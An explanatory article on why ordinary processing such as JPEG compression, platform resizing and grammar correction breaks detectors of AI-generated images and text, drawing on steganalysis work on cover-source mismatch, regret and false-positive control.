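# How benign transformations break detectors of machine-generated content, and what steganalysis teaches about it

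## What detectors measure and what happens to content before it reaches them

Detectors of machine-generated content estimate whether an image, text, recording or video came from a generative AI system. Journals, schools and online services use them, sometimes with serious consequences. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened every submission to its position-paper track with a commercial detector, Pangram, and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*). A detector works best on material that resembles what its developers trained and tuned it on. Ordinary handling, such as compressing a picture or correcting a paragraph's grammar, can remove that resemblance without any reader noticing. Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of secret messages in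 image files, met the same problem nearly twenty years ago, and many of their definitions and remedies also apply to detectors of machine-generated content.

### A photograph and an essay on their way to a detector

Suppose someone photographs a street market with a phone. The phone's image signal processor, a dedicated piece of hardware, takes the raw sensor reading, removes noise, fills in the colours that each sensor point did not record (demosaicing), sets the white balance, adjusts colour and tone, and sharpens the image (*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, 2026). Some phones now add generative modules that can invent detail in zoomed or night shots. Phones also merge several exposures from several cameras by default, and *Deepfakes* (2025) argues that developers must therefore include such pictures among their "real" training examples. The owner then brightens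 the picture and saves it as a JPEG, which shrinks the file by rounding off fine detail.

Social platforms then shrink and recompress images when people upload them. *TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) sent 60,000 images through each of three platforms and compared what came back. Facebook shrank anything wider than 720 pixels to that width, X did the same at 1,200 pixels, and Telegram capped the height at 800 pixels. The platforms also recompressed the files, at a JPEG quality of 87 on X, 85 on Telegram and anywhere from 61 to 92 on Facebook. At these settings, a 12-megapixel phone picture of 4032 by 3024 pixels returns from Facebook at 720 by 540, with about 3% of its pixels. Platforms change such settings often, so these figures go out of date quickly. A single upload is also mild compared with the test in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025),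 which passed each image through two to six rounds of sending on services such as WhatsApp, WeChat and Instagram.

A generated picture skips the first step but then goes through the same steps as a photograph, though its size can change how a platform treats it. X did not resize or compress images of 768 by 768 pixels or smaller, and two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion in the *TrueFake* collection produce pictures of 768 or 512 pixels a side. Such a picture could therefore pass through X unchanged, while the market photograph lost nine tenths of its pixels.

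The last change happens inside the detector, which crops or shrinks each picture to the size its network accepts. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) count this step as part of the problem in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* Developers often prefer cropping because shrinking tends to erase the high-frequency traces of generation, the tiny variations from one pixel to the next (*Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, 2025).

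An essay may also change before it reaches a detector, though less visibly. A student might draft it in an editor with a built-in language model. In the editor that participants used for *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), a writer selects a passage and presses a shortcut, and the model proposes a version with corrected grammar unless the writer requests something else. The writer accepts or rejects the proposal. When the student pastes the finished text into a submission form, the form may drop the formatting, straighten the quotation marks or change the line breaks.

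The grammar step matters most. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) compares a reviewer's own words ("The results is quite surprising, and analysis is quite thorough") with an AI-polished version that praises a "thorough and insightful analysis". The polished version gives the same opinion in better English, but Pangram classified the original as human-written and the polished version as AI-generated. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram also flagged 64–80% of lightly edited abstracts, and its competitor GPTZero flagged 38–49%.

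A *processing pipeline* is the ordered series of steps, with their settings, that content passes through between its creation and the detector. The definition includes order and settings because both change the result. For example, shrinking a picture and then compressing it produces different pixels from compressing it and then shrinking it. A *benign transformation* is ordinary processing that preserves the content's meaning or appearance and is not meant to fool a detector.

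### Three families of detector

Most commercial detectors are classifiers. A developer collects labelled examples of human and machine-generated content and trains a neural network to tell them apart. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes the usual method for text, in which the developer takes writing from before 2022 and has a language model rewrite each piece, so that the human and machine versions share their subject matter. The network can use any difference that separates the examples. In images, this is often a difference in fine texture. Many image generators enlarge a small internal image to full size, which makes neighbouring pixels correlated, and a classifier can learn to detect those correlations. Resizing also correlates neighbouring pixels, in real photographs as well as generated ones, so a platform's thumbnail routine can imitate or overwrite the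 pattern the classifier measures.

Other detectors need no labelled examples. They compute a score from a frozen model trained earlier for a different purpose. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines two such scores. The first measures how much a picture changes when it passes through the compressing and decompressing parts of an image generator, on the reasoning that a generator reproduces machine-made pictures more faithfully than photographs. The second measures how much a general-purpose vision model's description of the picture (a list of numbers) shifts when faint random noise is added, on the assumption that the descriptions of real photographs shift less. Text detectors of this kind usually rely on probability. The tool GLTR, for instance, looks up the probability and rank of each word or word fragment under a reference language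 model, as *AEyeDE* (2026) explains. Machine-written text tends to consist of likely choices. Grammar correction also replaces unlikely choices with likely ones, which suggests why a corrected essay might score closer to machine-written text.

Classifiers and training-free scores look for unintended traces, while a third family of detectors checks for a mark that the AI provider added deliberately. A *watermark* is a faint bias in the content itself, in its word choice, pixels or sound wave. In KGW, an early text scheme, a secret key and the preceding word fragment together determine a "green list" of fragments, which the model favours as it writes. The detector uses the key to count the green fragments. If the list always covers half the vocabulary, a text of 200 fragments without the watermark should contain about 100 green ones, and fewer than one such text in 50,000 would reach 130. *Are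 AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, that Anthropic has adapted it for Claude, and that OpenAI offers its own, textGrain. With *signed metadata*, the provider attaches a cryptographic signature to the file's metadata, the block of information that accompanies the content, and anyone can verify it. The verification is exact, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that metadata is easy to separate from the content, which leaves nothing to verify.

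### From score to verdict

Apart from a signature check, each of these methods produces a number, the *score*, and flags an item if its score exceeds a chosen cut-off, the *threshold*. Nakajima and Mizuno set theirs by scoring thousands of human-written abstracts from before ChatGPT, none of them used in training, and choosing the value that only 1% exceeded. The share of human-made items above the threshold is the *false-positive rate* (FPR), and the share of machine-made items above it is the *true-positive rate* (TPR). "TPR at 1% FPR" is the share of machine-made items a detector catches when its threshold flags 1% of human-made ones. Evaluators like this measure because a false positive means accusing an innocent person.

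A third measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen human-made one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Values below 0.5 are also possible. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the noise score that Zhou and Wang examined had an AUROC of 0.408 in one ordinary configuration, so it tended to rank real photographs as more suspicious than generated ones.

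An invented example with 100 human essays and 100 machine-written ones shows how these measures can part company.

| Essays | Number | Score as written | Score after grammar correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Human | 9 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Human | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Machine | 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Machine | 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Machine | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Before correction, a threshold of 0.80 flags one of the 100 human essays and 80 of the 100 machine essays, so the FPR is 1% and the TPR is 80%. Pairing each machine essay with each human essay gives 10,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the machine essay scores higher. The 80 high-scoring machine essays each score higher than 99 human essays (7,920 pairs), the 15 in the middle each score higher than 90 (1,350 pairs), and the lowest five score higher than none. The AUROC is therefore 9,270 out of 10,000,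 or 0.927.

Suppose a grammar tool is run on all 200 essays and changes only the scores of the nine human essays in the middle, from 0.60 to 0.85. With the threshold still at 0.80, the detector now flags ten human essays, and the FPR rises from 1% to 10%. The TPR is still 80%, and the AUROC is still 0.927 because the ranking of human essays relative to machine essays hasn't changed. Anyone who reported only the AUROC would call this detector robust to grammar correction. Raising the threshold to 0.87 would bring the FPR back to 1% and keep the TPR at 80%, but the operator would have to know that the scores had shifted.

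If 500 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, the detector catches 400 of the 500 both before and after the correction. The number of human-written essays it wrongly flags rises from 95 to 950.

Real thresholds are about as delicate. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested existing image detectors on genuine smartphone photographs. At the common default threshold of 0.5, some detectors flagged none of them, and one, DIRE, flagged 98.1%. Operators also shift the threshold without realizing it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero rarely flagged college admissions essays from before ChatGPT, but that accepting lower confidence and counting the label "mixed" as AI use raised false positives by an order of magnitude.

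Watermarks partly avoid this difficulty, because a threshold can be calculated from the mathematics of the key without any sample of human writing, as in the green-list count. But Dao and colleagues note that the SynthID-Text detector Google most likely runs takes its threshold from a sample of unmarked text, so the guarantee holds only for text that resembles the sample.

### When the material changes

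*Distribution shift* is a statistical difference between the data on which developers train or tune a system and the data on which people use it. For a detector, let *s* be the score, *t* the threshold and *X* a random human-made item. The developer chooses *t* so that P(*s*(*X*) > *t*) is 1%. If every item first goes through a transformation *T*, the false positive rate becomes P(*s*(*T*(*X*)) > *t*), which the developer's calibration does not determine.

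Researchers often generate one data set with one set of tools and settings and split it at random into training and test parts. Mallet, Cogranne and colleagues (2025) complain in *How Much is the Source Mismatch an Important Problem for Deepfake Detection?* that the two parts then match by construction. Such a test hides how a detector handles content unlike its training data, which is what it meets outside the laboratory. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied an openly available Pangram model to a control collection of web pages, using a threshold that gave a 1% FPR on benchmark text. The model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Those rates are somewhat too high, because the method counts every flagged control page as an error. But the errors clustered by website, which suggests that page templates caused them rather than the prose.

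Benign transformations are only one cause of distribution shift, and two others get more attention. Ren and colleagues list deliberate rewriting to evade detection and the release of new language models, along with slow change in how people write. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on a vendor's earlier models and tested them on the next one, TPR at 1% FPR fell from above 99% to 3.8% at the sharpest change of generation. The human abstracts had not changed, so neither had the FPR. Evasion also leaves the FPR unchanged, because somebody searches for the rewriting that a particular detector misses and applies it only to machine-made text. Ordinary processing involves no search and affects everybody's content. Platforms compress real photographs as well as fakes, and grammar tools correct essays that students wrote themselves as well as generated ones. Processing can therefore raise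 false positives as well as lower detection, and Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, trace most of the damage it did to image detectors to false alarms on real pictures.

These categories overlap somewhat. Strong compression may be a platform's default or someone's attempt to remove a trace, and the resulting pixels are the same. AI polishing is harder to classify because a machine wrote some of the words in the polished paragraph. Flagging that paragraph is an error if the rule bans generated essays, but arguably correct if it bans any AI assistance. Phones with generative zoom raise the same question about photographs.

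### The older field

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary file, such as a photo, so that nobody suspects the message exists. The original file is the *cover*, and a file carrying a message is a *stego file*. A simple method for images changes selected brightness values by one on a scale of 0 to 255. Better methods concentrate the changes in textured areas, where natural noise masks them. Steganalysis is the detection of such messages. The analyst only has to decide whether a file contains a message, not read it, and usually does so with a classifier trained on covers and stego files.

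Steganalysis, like AI-content detection, looks for a weak statistical trace in material that varies a great deal. Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, call the steganalyst's signal "extremely weak" compared with the differences that cameras and software produce among cover images. Steganalysts therefore work largely on the *noise residual*, which is what remains of an image after subtracting a denoised copy. *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024) explains that enhancement and compression change this noise, and steganalysts call the resulting problem cover-source mismatch. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, also use noise residuals to look for generated images, with a network trained for steganalysis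 on millions of images.

Steganalysts can hide a message in any cover they choose, which gives them two files that differ only in the message. They can then vary the processing and keep everything else the same. Researchers can't do this with photographs and generated images, because no generated image matches a photograph in everything except how it was made. Gushchin and colleagues get as close as they can by describing each real image in words and giving the description to several generators. This matches the subject matter, but the real images come from the web and have already been affected by cameras, editing and compression, while the generated ones come straight from the model.

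## Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis

Steganalysts can vary one processing step and keep everything else the same, but they were slow to use this ability. The first signs of cover-source mismatch date from the mid-2000s, and thorough studies of its causes began only in 2018.

### How steganalysts found the problem

In the mid-2000s, researchers noticed that the same detection method could do well on one image collection and poorly on another. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues recount in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* (2022) that when early experimenters trained a classifier on pictures from one camera, it performed far worse on pictures from another.

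The problem became hard to ignore in 2010, during a contest called BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System). The organizers supplied training images that a single script had developed from raw camera files, but some of the test images were JPEGs straight out of a camera. Every competitor's performance dropped on those JPEGs, according to the 2024 review by Mallet and colleagues. The JPEGs came from a camera that was missing from the training set, and later accounts tended to stress the camera. Giboulot and colleagues point out that the JPEGs had also gone through an extra round of compression. The contest results therefore can't be used to tell whether the camera or the processing caused the drop.

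The BOSS images became a standard test collection, BOSSbase, which caused problems for designers of hiding schemes too. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) warned that designers who work with a single image source may over-tune their schemes to it, so that the schemes work badly on images from other sources.

*Steganalysis into the Wild* (Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas, 2018) compared how hard different image sources are to analyse. JPEG settings and the software that develops raw files greatly changed detection performance, while the sensor model and light sensitivity setting (ISO) mattered little. A detector moved from one source to another could still fail badly, even when only the camera changed. The review cites an experiment from *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues, 2020) in which changing the camera raised the error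 rate from 15% to that of random guessing, which is 50% when covers and stego files are equally common.

By then the same researchers had built a contest around the problem, described in *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* (Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas, 2019). They drew on many image sources, used several hiding schemes for colour JPEGs, and ranked entrants at a prescribed false-positive rate. A team from Binghamton University won, and every team in the contest's hall of fame used deep learning. On the ALASKA results page, the organizers nevertheless concluded that much work towards robust steganalysis remained, because performance still varied with the type of image. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's announcement of the second contest, *ALASKA 2 Steganalysis Challenge* (2020), said that real-world use of the best existing techniques was "hardly possible".

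### Why a faint signal makes mismatch so damaging

A detector converts each image into a list of numbers, called *features*, that describe properties such as how neighbouring pixels vary together. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the images from one source form a cloud of points. Hiding a message changes some values in the file very slightly, which moves the point a short distance. Steganalysts often assume that a given hiding scheme moves points in roughly the same direction whatever the source, which they call the *shift hypothesis*. The clouds of two sources can be much farther apart than the distance a hidden message moves a point.

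In an invented example with two features, covers from source A sit at (0, 0), and a hidden message adds 1 to the first feature, so stego images from source A sit at (1, 0). One detector flags an image if its first feature exceeds 0.5. Another flags an image if its first feature plus half its second exceeds 0.5. Both detectors classify every image from source A correctly, so no test on source A can distinguish them.

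Source B has covers at (0, 3) and stego files at (1, 3). The one-feature detector still separates them perfectly, but the two-feature detector computes 1.5 for the covers and 2.5 for the stego files, so it flags everything. In source C, the covers are at (4, 3) and the stego files at (5, 3). Both detectors flag everything, so every cover is a false alarm. If the analyst had trained on source C and placed the boundary at 4.5 on the first feature, the detector would have missed every message in source A.

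Whether a mismatch harms performance depends on the detector as well as on the two sources. Mallet and colleagues therefore distinguish the *cover-source mismatch* (CSM), the difference between the two distributions, from the *CSM problem*, the loss of performance it causes in a particular detector.

In the invented example, stego files still score higher than covers from their own source, so a new threshold would repair either detector. Real processing can also change which features point to a message. JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from flat brightness to fine stripes. The weight of each pattern is called a *DCT coefficient*, after the discrete cosine transform that computes it. The review shows that when researchers developed the same raw images with three different programs, using only the simplest steps,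 the correlation between two of these coefficients almost reversed from one program to another. A detector that has learned one of these relationships as normal can find an irregularity in every picture from the other program, even if the picture contains no hidden message.

### Matched error, mismatched error and regret

Write ε(X, Y) for the error rate of a detector trained on source X and tested on source Y. Mallet and colleagues build their measures from this quantity:

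- The *matched error* of Y is ε(Y, Y), which steganalysts call the intrinsic difficulty of Y.
- The *mismatched error* is ε(X, Y) with X different from Y, which the review calls source inconsistency.
- The *regret* is ε(X, Y) − ε(Y, Y), the extra error on Y that comes from having trained on X.
- The *relative regret* is the regret divided by ε(Y, Y).

Readers of older papers should watch the vocabulary, since some use "source inconsistency" for the regret. The review illustrates the measures with a made-up pair of sources:

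| | Tested on X | Tested on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on X | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Trained on Y | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Mismatch adds more error on X than on Y, although the largest error, 0.38, comes from the detector trained on X and tested on Y. Y is a hard source, and even a detector trained on it has an error of 0.35, so the regret on Y is only 0.38 − 0.35 = 0.03. On X, the mismatched detector has an error of 0.33 and a matched detector would have an error of 0.20, so the regret is 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13. The relative regrets are about 9% on Y and 65% on X.

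Reading the table along its rows gives a different and often misleading impression. The error of the detector trained on X rises by 0.18 when it is tested on Y, but 0.15 of that is the difference in difficulty between the two sources. The error of the detector trained on Y falls from 0.35 to 0.33 when it is tested on X. A developer who looked only at that detector would conclude that it generalizes perfectly, although a detector trained on X would make about 40% fewer errors on X.

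Regret is asymmetric in real data as well. Giboulot and colleagues trained detectors on images from five cameras, including a Nikon D610 at a low ISO setting, whose pictures have very little noise, and a Canon EOS 500D at a high one. The matched error was 1.6% for the Nikon and 16.8% for the Canon. The detector trained on the Nikon had an error of 44.3% on Canon pictures (a regret of 27.5 points), while the detector trained on the Canon had an error of 14.6% on Nikon pictures (a regret of 13 points). A detector trained on nearly noiseless pictures probably learns to treat almost any irregularity as evidence of a message, and noisy pictures are full of irregularities. A detector trained on noisy pictures has to learn to ignore them.

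These percentages are more alarming than they look. The 2022 study's error rate, P_E, is the average of the false-positive and missed-detection rates at the threshold that minimizes that average on the test images, so the experimenters in effect chose the best threshold for each new source after seeing the answers. Source C in the invented example would have a P_E of zero, because its covers and stego files remain perfectly separable. An error of 44.3% therefore means that the scores barely separated covers from stego files. An analyst who fixes the threshold in advance can do no better than this, and will often do worse.

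### Can a distance predict the regret?

Calculating the regret requires labelled images from the new source and a detector trained on them. An analyst with a suspect's files has neither. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to measure the distance between sources that predicts the regret without labels.

Abecidan, Itier and colleagues ran the most systematic test in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023). They developed raw images with 1,000 processing pipelines that combined different denoising, downsampling and sharpening settings, and saved every result at the same JPEG quality. They then trained a simple detector on images from each pipeline and computed the regret for every pairing of training and test pipeline. When the two pipelines matched, the error ranged from 11% to 30%.

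They compared three distances with these regrets. The simplest is the distance between the average feature values of the two sources. Sources that were far apart by this measure produced high regret, but sources that were close together sometimes did too. The maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the whole distributions, was even less reliable for sources that were close by that measure.

The best predictor was the *chordal distance*, which compares the directions in which each cloud of points spreads out. The researchers found the main directions of variation in each source, measured the angles θ between the two sets of directions, and averaged sin²θ. The result is 0 if both clouds vary along the same directions and 1 if their directions are perpendicular. A single pair of directions at 30 degrees would give 0.25. The directions might matter more than the averages because a detector learns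 to ignore the natural variation in its training covers, and ordinary variation in an unfamiliar direction can look like the effect of a message.

The researchers also used each distance to pick a training source for every target. Choosing by the chordal distance gave a regret above 5 points for at most 2% of targets, compared with 14–20% for the distance between averages, though the worst regret was still 16 points. No distance of this kind can predict regret completely, because the distance is the same from X to Y as from Y to X, while regret can differ by direction, as with the 0.03 and 0.13 in the two-source table. The experiment also used linear classifiers and a single hiding scheme, so the chordal distance may predict the regret of neural networks less well.

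### Which processing steps cause the most damage

Mallet and colleagues collected relative regrets from five earlier studies and sorted the causes of mismatch into six groups, in the order they usually occur: image content, camera, colour processing, filtering, resizing and JPEG compression. Later steps generally had larger effects than earlier ones, and JPEG compression had the largest.

Textured images are harder to analyse than smooth ones, but detectors trained on textured images transfer to smooth ones better than the reverse. The camera's ISO setting has a moderate effect, while aperture and exposure time matter little. Giboulot and colleagues isolated the effect of ISO by photographing identical scenes with one Leica camera at ISO 160, 320 and 640. Training at one setting and testing at another produced 2 to 10 points of regret.

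**Colour and filtering.** Colour processing includes demosaicing, white balance and tone adjustment. Filtering includes denoising, blurring and sharpening, and has a strong effect because it changes the fine noise in which steganalysts look for messages. The review's estimate for colour processing is less reliable because it relies heavily on a study with very low error rates, where even a small increase in error produces a large relative regret. An increase of four percentage points gives a relative regret of 400% if the error rate starts at 1%, but 20% if it starts at 20%.

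The resizing category covers cropping and resampling, which affect a detector very differently. Cropping removes rows or columns of pixels and leaves the others unchanged, so the pixel statistics survive. However, it can shift a JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks out of line with the grid used to process the picture. If someone removes three columns from the left, saving the picture again creates new blocks that straddle the old ones, while removing eight columns keeps the grids aligned. Resampling computes new pixels from several old ones, which smooths out some of the image's texture. If a program halves an image's width and height by averaging groups of four pixels, and each pixel carries independent random noise, this halves the strength of the noise. The review classes resampling as a strong cause of mismatch, but it also cites evidence that shrinking images can reduce the regret between sources,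 perhaps because it removes some of the fine detail in which they differ.

When a program saves a JPEG, it divides each DCT coefficient by a step size, which depends on the quality setting, and rounds to a whole number. A coefficient of 23 is stored as 2 if the step is 10 and as 6 if the step is 4. A step of 10 rounds all values between −5 and 5 to zero, while a step of 4 does so only for values between −2 and 2. Many schemes hide messages by changing the stored numbers by one, so the quality setting affects both the statistics of the original image and how much the hidden message alters it. Compressing a picture twice leaves further patterns. Even the program that writes the file can matter, as Beneš, Hofer and Böhme found in *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error in Image Steganalysis* (2022).

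The ranking is only a rough guide to where to look first. Most studies changed one step at a time, but steps interact, as resampling and sharpening do, and their order may matter. The studies also used different detectors and data.

Sources also change over time. In *Agility for Steganalysis* (2026), Zorek, Pevný and Böhme studied messages hidden in the structure of JPEG files, such as in comment fields. They collected 30,000 JPEGs from the Wayback Machine, a web archive, with 1,000 for each year from 1995 to 2024. Over that period, the files used a growing variety of structural elements, arranged in more ways, partly because of new compression software. Each of six social platforms also had its own two or three characteristic file layouts. A detector's training covers can therefore go out of date even if nobody invents a new way to hide messages.

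### Deep networks did not solve the problem

Neural networks did well in both ALASKA contests, with low false-positive rates on deliberately varied images, so Giboulot and colleagues tested whether they had overcome cover-source mismatch. They used EfficientNet, a modern image-recognition network, to detect messages hidden with J-UNIWARD, a leading scheme for JPEGs. Each data set contained 10,000 covers and a stego version of each.

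In the most revealing experiment, the researchers developed raw images from one camera in seven ways, using three demosaicing algorithms, two strengths of sharpening and two of denoising. The scenes, camera and ISO setting stayed the same. For the Canon EOS 500D, detectors trained and tested on images developed the same way had an error of 0.1% with bilinear demosaicing, which fills in missing colours by simple averaging, and 1.5% with a slightly more elaborate algorithm called PPG. Few people could tell the bilinear and PPG versions of a photograph apart, but the bilinear detector's error rose to 49.5% on PPG images, about the same as guessing, and the PPG detector's error rose to 30.1% on bilinear images.

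With the low-noise Nikon D610, regret stayed below 9 points except for detectors trained on bilinear images, for which it reached 21. With the Nikon and a Panasonic camera, detectors lost 2 points or less when only the sharpening strength changed. Image content mattered less than processing. In a test with a Sony camera, detectors lost up to 12 or 13 points when the images switched between smooth and textured but the processing stayed the same, and up to 32 when the processing changed.

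Training on an even mixture of all the pipelines kept the regret to 6 points or less in these processing tests, but the researchers tested the detector only on pipelines in that mixture. This helps to explain the ALASKA results, because a network can learn to handle the kinds of variety in its training data and still fail on a kind missing from that data.

### Why false alarms count for more

P_E weights false alarms and missed messages equally, but analysts rarely do. Hidden messages are rare, and accusing an innocent person is harmful, so Giboulot and colleagues say the ideal detector lets the analyst control the false-positive rate while minimizing missed messages.

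Suppose 100 of 100,000 images contain a message. One detector has a false-positive rate of 10% and misses 10% of messages, so it finds 90 of the images with messages and wrongly flags 9,990 others. Another has a false-positive rate of 1% and misses 19%, so it finds 81 and wrongly flags 999. Both have an average error of 10%, but the second produces a tenth as many false positives. For this reason, ALASKA's results list the share of messages each team missed at a 5% false-positive rate, and AI-detection researchers report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

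Mismatch undermines this kind of control. In the invented example, a threshold that flagged no covers from source A flagged every cover from source C.

### What carries over to AI-generated content

The steganalyst's cover source corresponds to the camera or writer, and the processing pipeline, that produce human-made content. The hiding scheme corresponds to the AI generator. Steganalysts treat a change of scheme as a separate problem, *stego-scheme mismatch*, which arises when the messages in training and testing are hidden by different methods or have different lengths. Geometrically, a new method moves covers in a different direction, and a shorter message moves them a shorter distance.

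In AI detection, the counterpart of stego-scheme mismatch is the arrival of a new language model, which defeated Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors. Grammar correction and platform compression correspond to cover-source mismatch because they also alter human-made items. A text with only a few AI-written phrases resembles an image with a very short hidden message.

Regret carries over almost unchanged to detectors of machine-generated content, where it measures how much of an increase in error better training could in principle remove. Suppose a detector has an error of 5% on original images and 30% on images that a platform has compressed, while a second detector, trained on compressed images, has an error of 12% on them. The regret is the 18-point difference between the two detectors on compressed images. The other 7 points of the increase reflect how much harder compressed images are to classify,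 even for a detector trained on them. Reporting only the rise from 5% to 30% would not separate the part that training could fix from the part it could not.

One limit of the comparison is the order of events. Mallet and colleagues associate CSM with processing that happens *before* someone hides the message, so the processing changes the background but leaves the message intact. A platform compresses an AI-generated picture *after* the generator has made it, so compression can erase the generator's traces as well as change the background. AI detectors may therefore permanently lose more information than the steganalysis results suggest.

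A generated picture and a photograph don't come from the same original, so the two classes can also differ in subject, size, style and file format, and a classifier may use any of these differences. In steganalysis, a low matched error on properly paired files shows that the detector has found the effect of the message, but in AI detection it may only show that the photographs and generated pictures came from different sources.

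AI detectors, however, may have stronger evidence than steganalysis does, because hidden messages leave no visible trace, while a generated street scene may contain misspelled shop signs or impossible shadows. According to the review, tasks that depend on the meaning of the content suffer less from changes in recording and processing, because the pattern of interest is much stronger. A detector that relies on visible errors should therefore withstand compression better than one that relies on pixel noise, such as the residual-based detector of Pilavcı and colleagues. The steganalysis results apply most directly to noise-based detectors.

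Nearly all of these measurements also come from still images. The review found too little work on text, audio and video to rank the causes of mismatch in those media, so its finding that JPEG compression causes the most damage does not show how speech codecs or grammar tools would rank.

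## Image detectors after compression, resizing and cropping

Steganalysts rank JPEG compression and resampling among the most damaging processing steps, and social platforms apply both to most uploaded pictures. How much these steps harm a detector of generated images depends partly on which trace of generation it relies on.

### The traces that detectors rely on

Many classifiers rely on the correlations between neighbouring pixels that a generator creates when it enlarges its small internal image. Suppose one stage lengthens the row 10, 20, 14 by inserting the average between each pair, which gives 10, 15, 20, 17, 14. Every second value is then the mean of its two neighbours. Later layers obscure this regularity, but a weak form of it often survives. A detector called NPR, after "neighbouring pixel relationships", looks for it in the differences between adjacent pixels. Cameras also interpolate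 when they demosaic an image, so the detector has to tell one kind of interpolation from another.

Generators also leave traces in the finest detail of an image. Any picture combines patterns of different *spatial frequency*, from slow changes across a sky to pixels that alternate between light and dark. In photographs, the strength of these patterns falls steadily as the frequency rises. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* that the strength falls in the same way in generated images over most of the range, but turns upwards near the highest frequencies.

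They attribute the upturn to activation functions, the simple non-linear operations between a network's layers. Squaring cos(x), for example, gives ½ + ½cos(2x), which contains a wave of twice the original frequency. Repeating such operations over many layers can push energy towards the highest frequencies. When the researchers removed the activation functions from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the part that compresses and decompresses images, the upturn almost disappeared.

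The researchers then used this part of the spectrum to help train a detector. They measured the gain in *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on generated images. Every frequency band that included the top of the range added at least 1.9 points, while a band that stopped at 90% of the maximum added 0.3. The most useful evidence is therefore in the frequencies that compression and shrinking remove first.

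The decoder, the last part of many generators, turns a compact internal representation into pixels and leaves its own traces. In *How Much is the Source Mismatch an Important Problem for Deepfake Detection?*, Mallet and colleagues trained a detector on images from the generator Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, and its error was 1.3%. When they replaced only the generator's decoder, ten of the eleven replacements raised the error to between 13% and 24%. The exception was a fine-tuned decoder from the same model family. The same experiment on another generator, Kandinsky 2.2, barely changed the error, so detectors do not all depend equally on the decoder's traces.

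One of the training-free scores that Zhou and Wang examined tests directly for the decoder by measuring reconstruction error, which is how much a picture changes in a generator's autoencoder. This error should be lower for generated pictures than for photographs, but later processing should narrow the difference. A compressed generated picture is no longer exactly what the decoder produced, so its error should rise towards that of a photograph. A heavily compressed photograph has lost much of the fine detail that an autoencoder struggles to reproduce, so its error may fall.

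### JPEG and a faint checkerboard

Suppose a generator leaves a faint checkerboard across a picture, making pixels alternately one brightness level too light and one too dark on a scale of 0 to 255. The pattern would be invisible to the eye, but a detector could find it by averaging over thousands of pixels.

JPEG represents each block of an image as a weighted sum of 64 patterns. It stores each weight (a DCT coefficient) as a whole number of steps, and software multiplies that number by the step size to display the picture. With a step of 10, weights of 12 and 13 are both stored as 1 and both come back as 10. If a generator's trace had raised the weight from 12 to 13, saving the file would erase that change.

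Rounding sometimes enlarges a difference instead. When rounded to the nearest 10, weights of 14.5 and 15.5 become 10 and 20, so a difference of 1 becomes 10. If a picture's weights were spread evenly, a trace of size 1 would cross a rounding boundary in one block out of ten and vanish in the other nine. Its average effect would be the same as before rounding, but rounding errors of up to 5 in either direction would obscure it. In the finest patterns, the weights mostly cluster around zero, far from any boundary, so nearly all of them round to zero and the trace disappears.

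The checkerboard consists almost entirely of these finest patterns. On a plain grey area, its largest weight is about 6.6, for the finest of the 64 patterns, and no other weight exceeds 2.4. The widely used libjpeg software sets the step for that finest pattern to 1 at quality 100, 20 at quality 90, 50 at quality 75 and 79 at quality 60. At quality 100 it stores 6.6 as 7, and the checkerboard survives. At quality 90, which most people would consider high, it divides 6.6 by 20 and rounds to zero. The smaller weights also round to zero, so the whole checkerboard disappears. The grey area hardly changes, because the step for a block's average brightness is only 3 at quality 90, which limits the error in that average to about a fifth of a brightness level.

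Compression also adds patterns. The program rounds each block separately, which leaves small jumps at block edges, every eight pixels, in both photographs and generated pictures. Many programs also halve the resolution of the colour information before compressing it, so a trace that exists only in colour is resized as well.

### Resizing and cropping

If a program halves the picture's width and height by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels, each block contains two pixels that are one level too light and two that are one level too dark. These deviations average to zero, so the checkerboard vanishes even without rounding.

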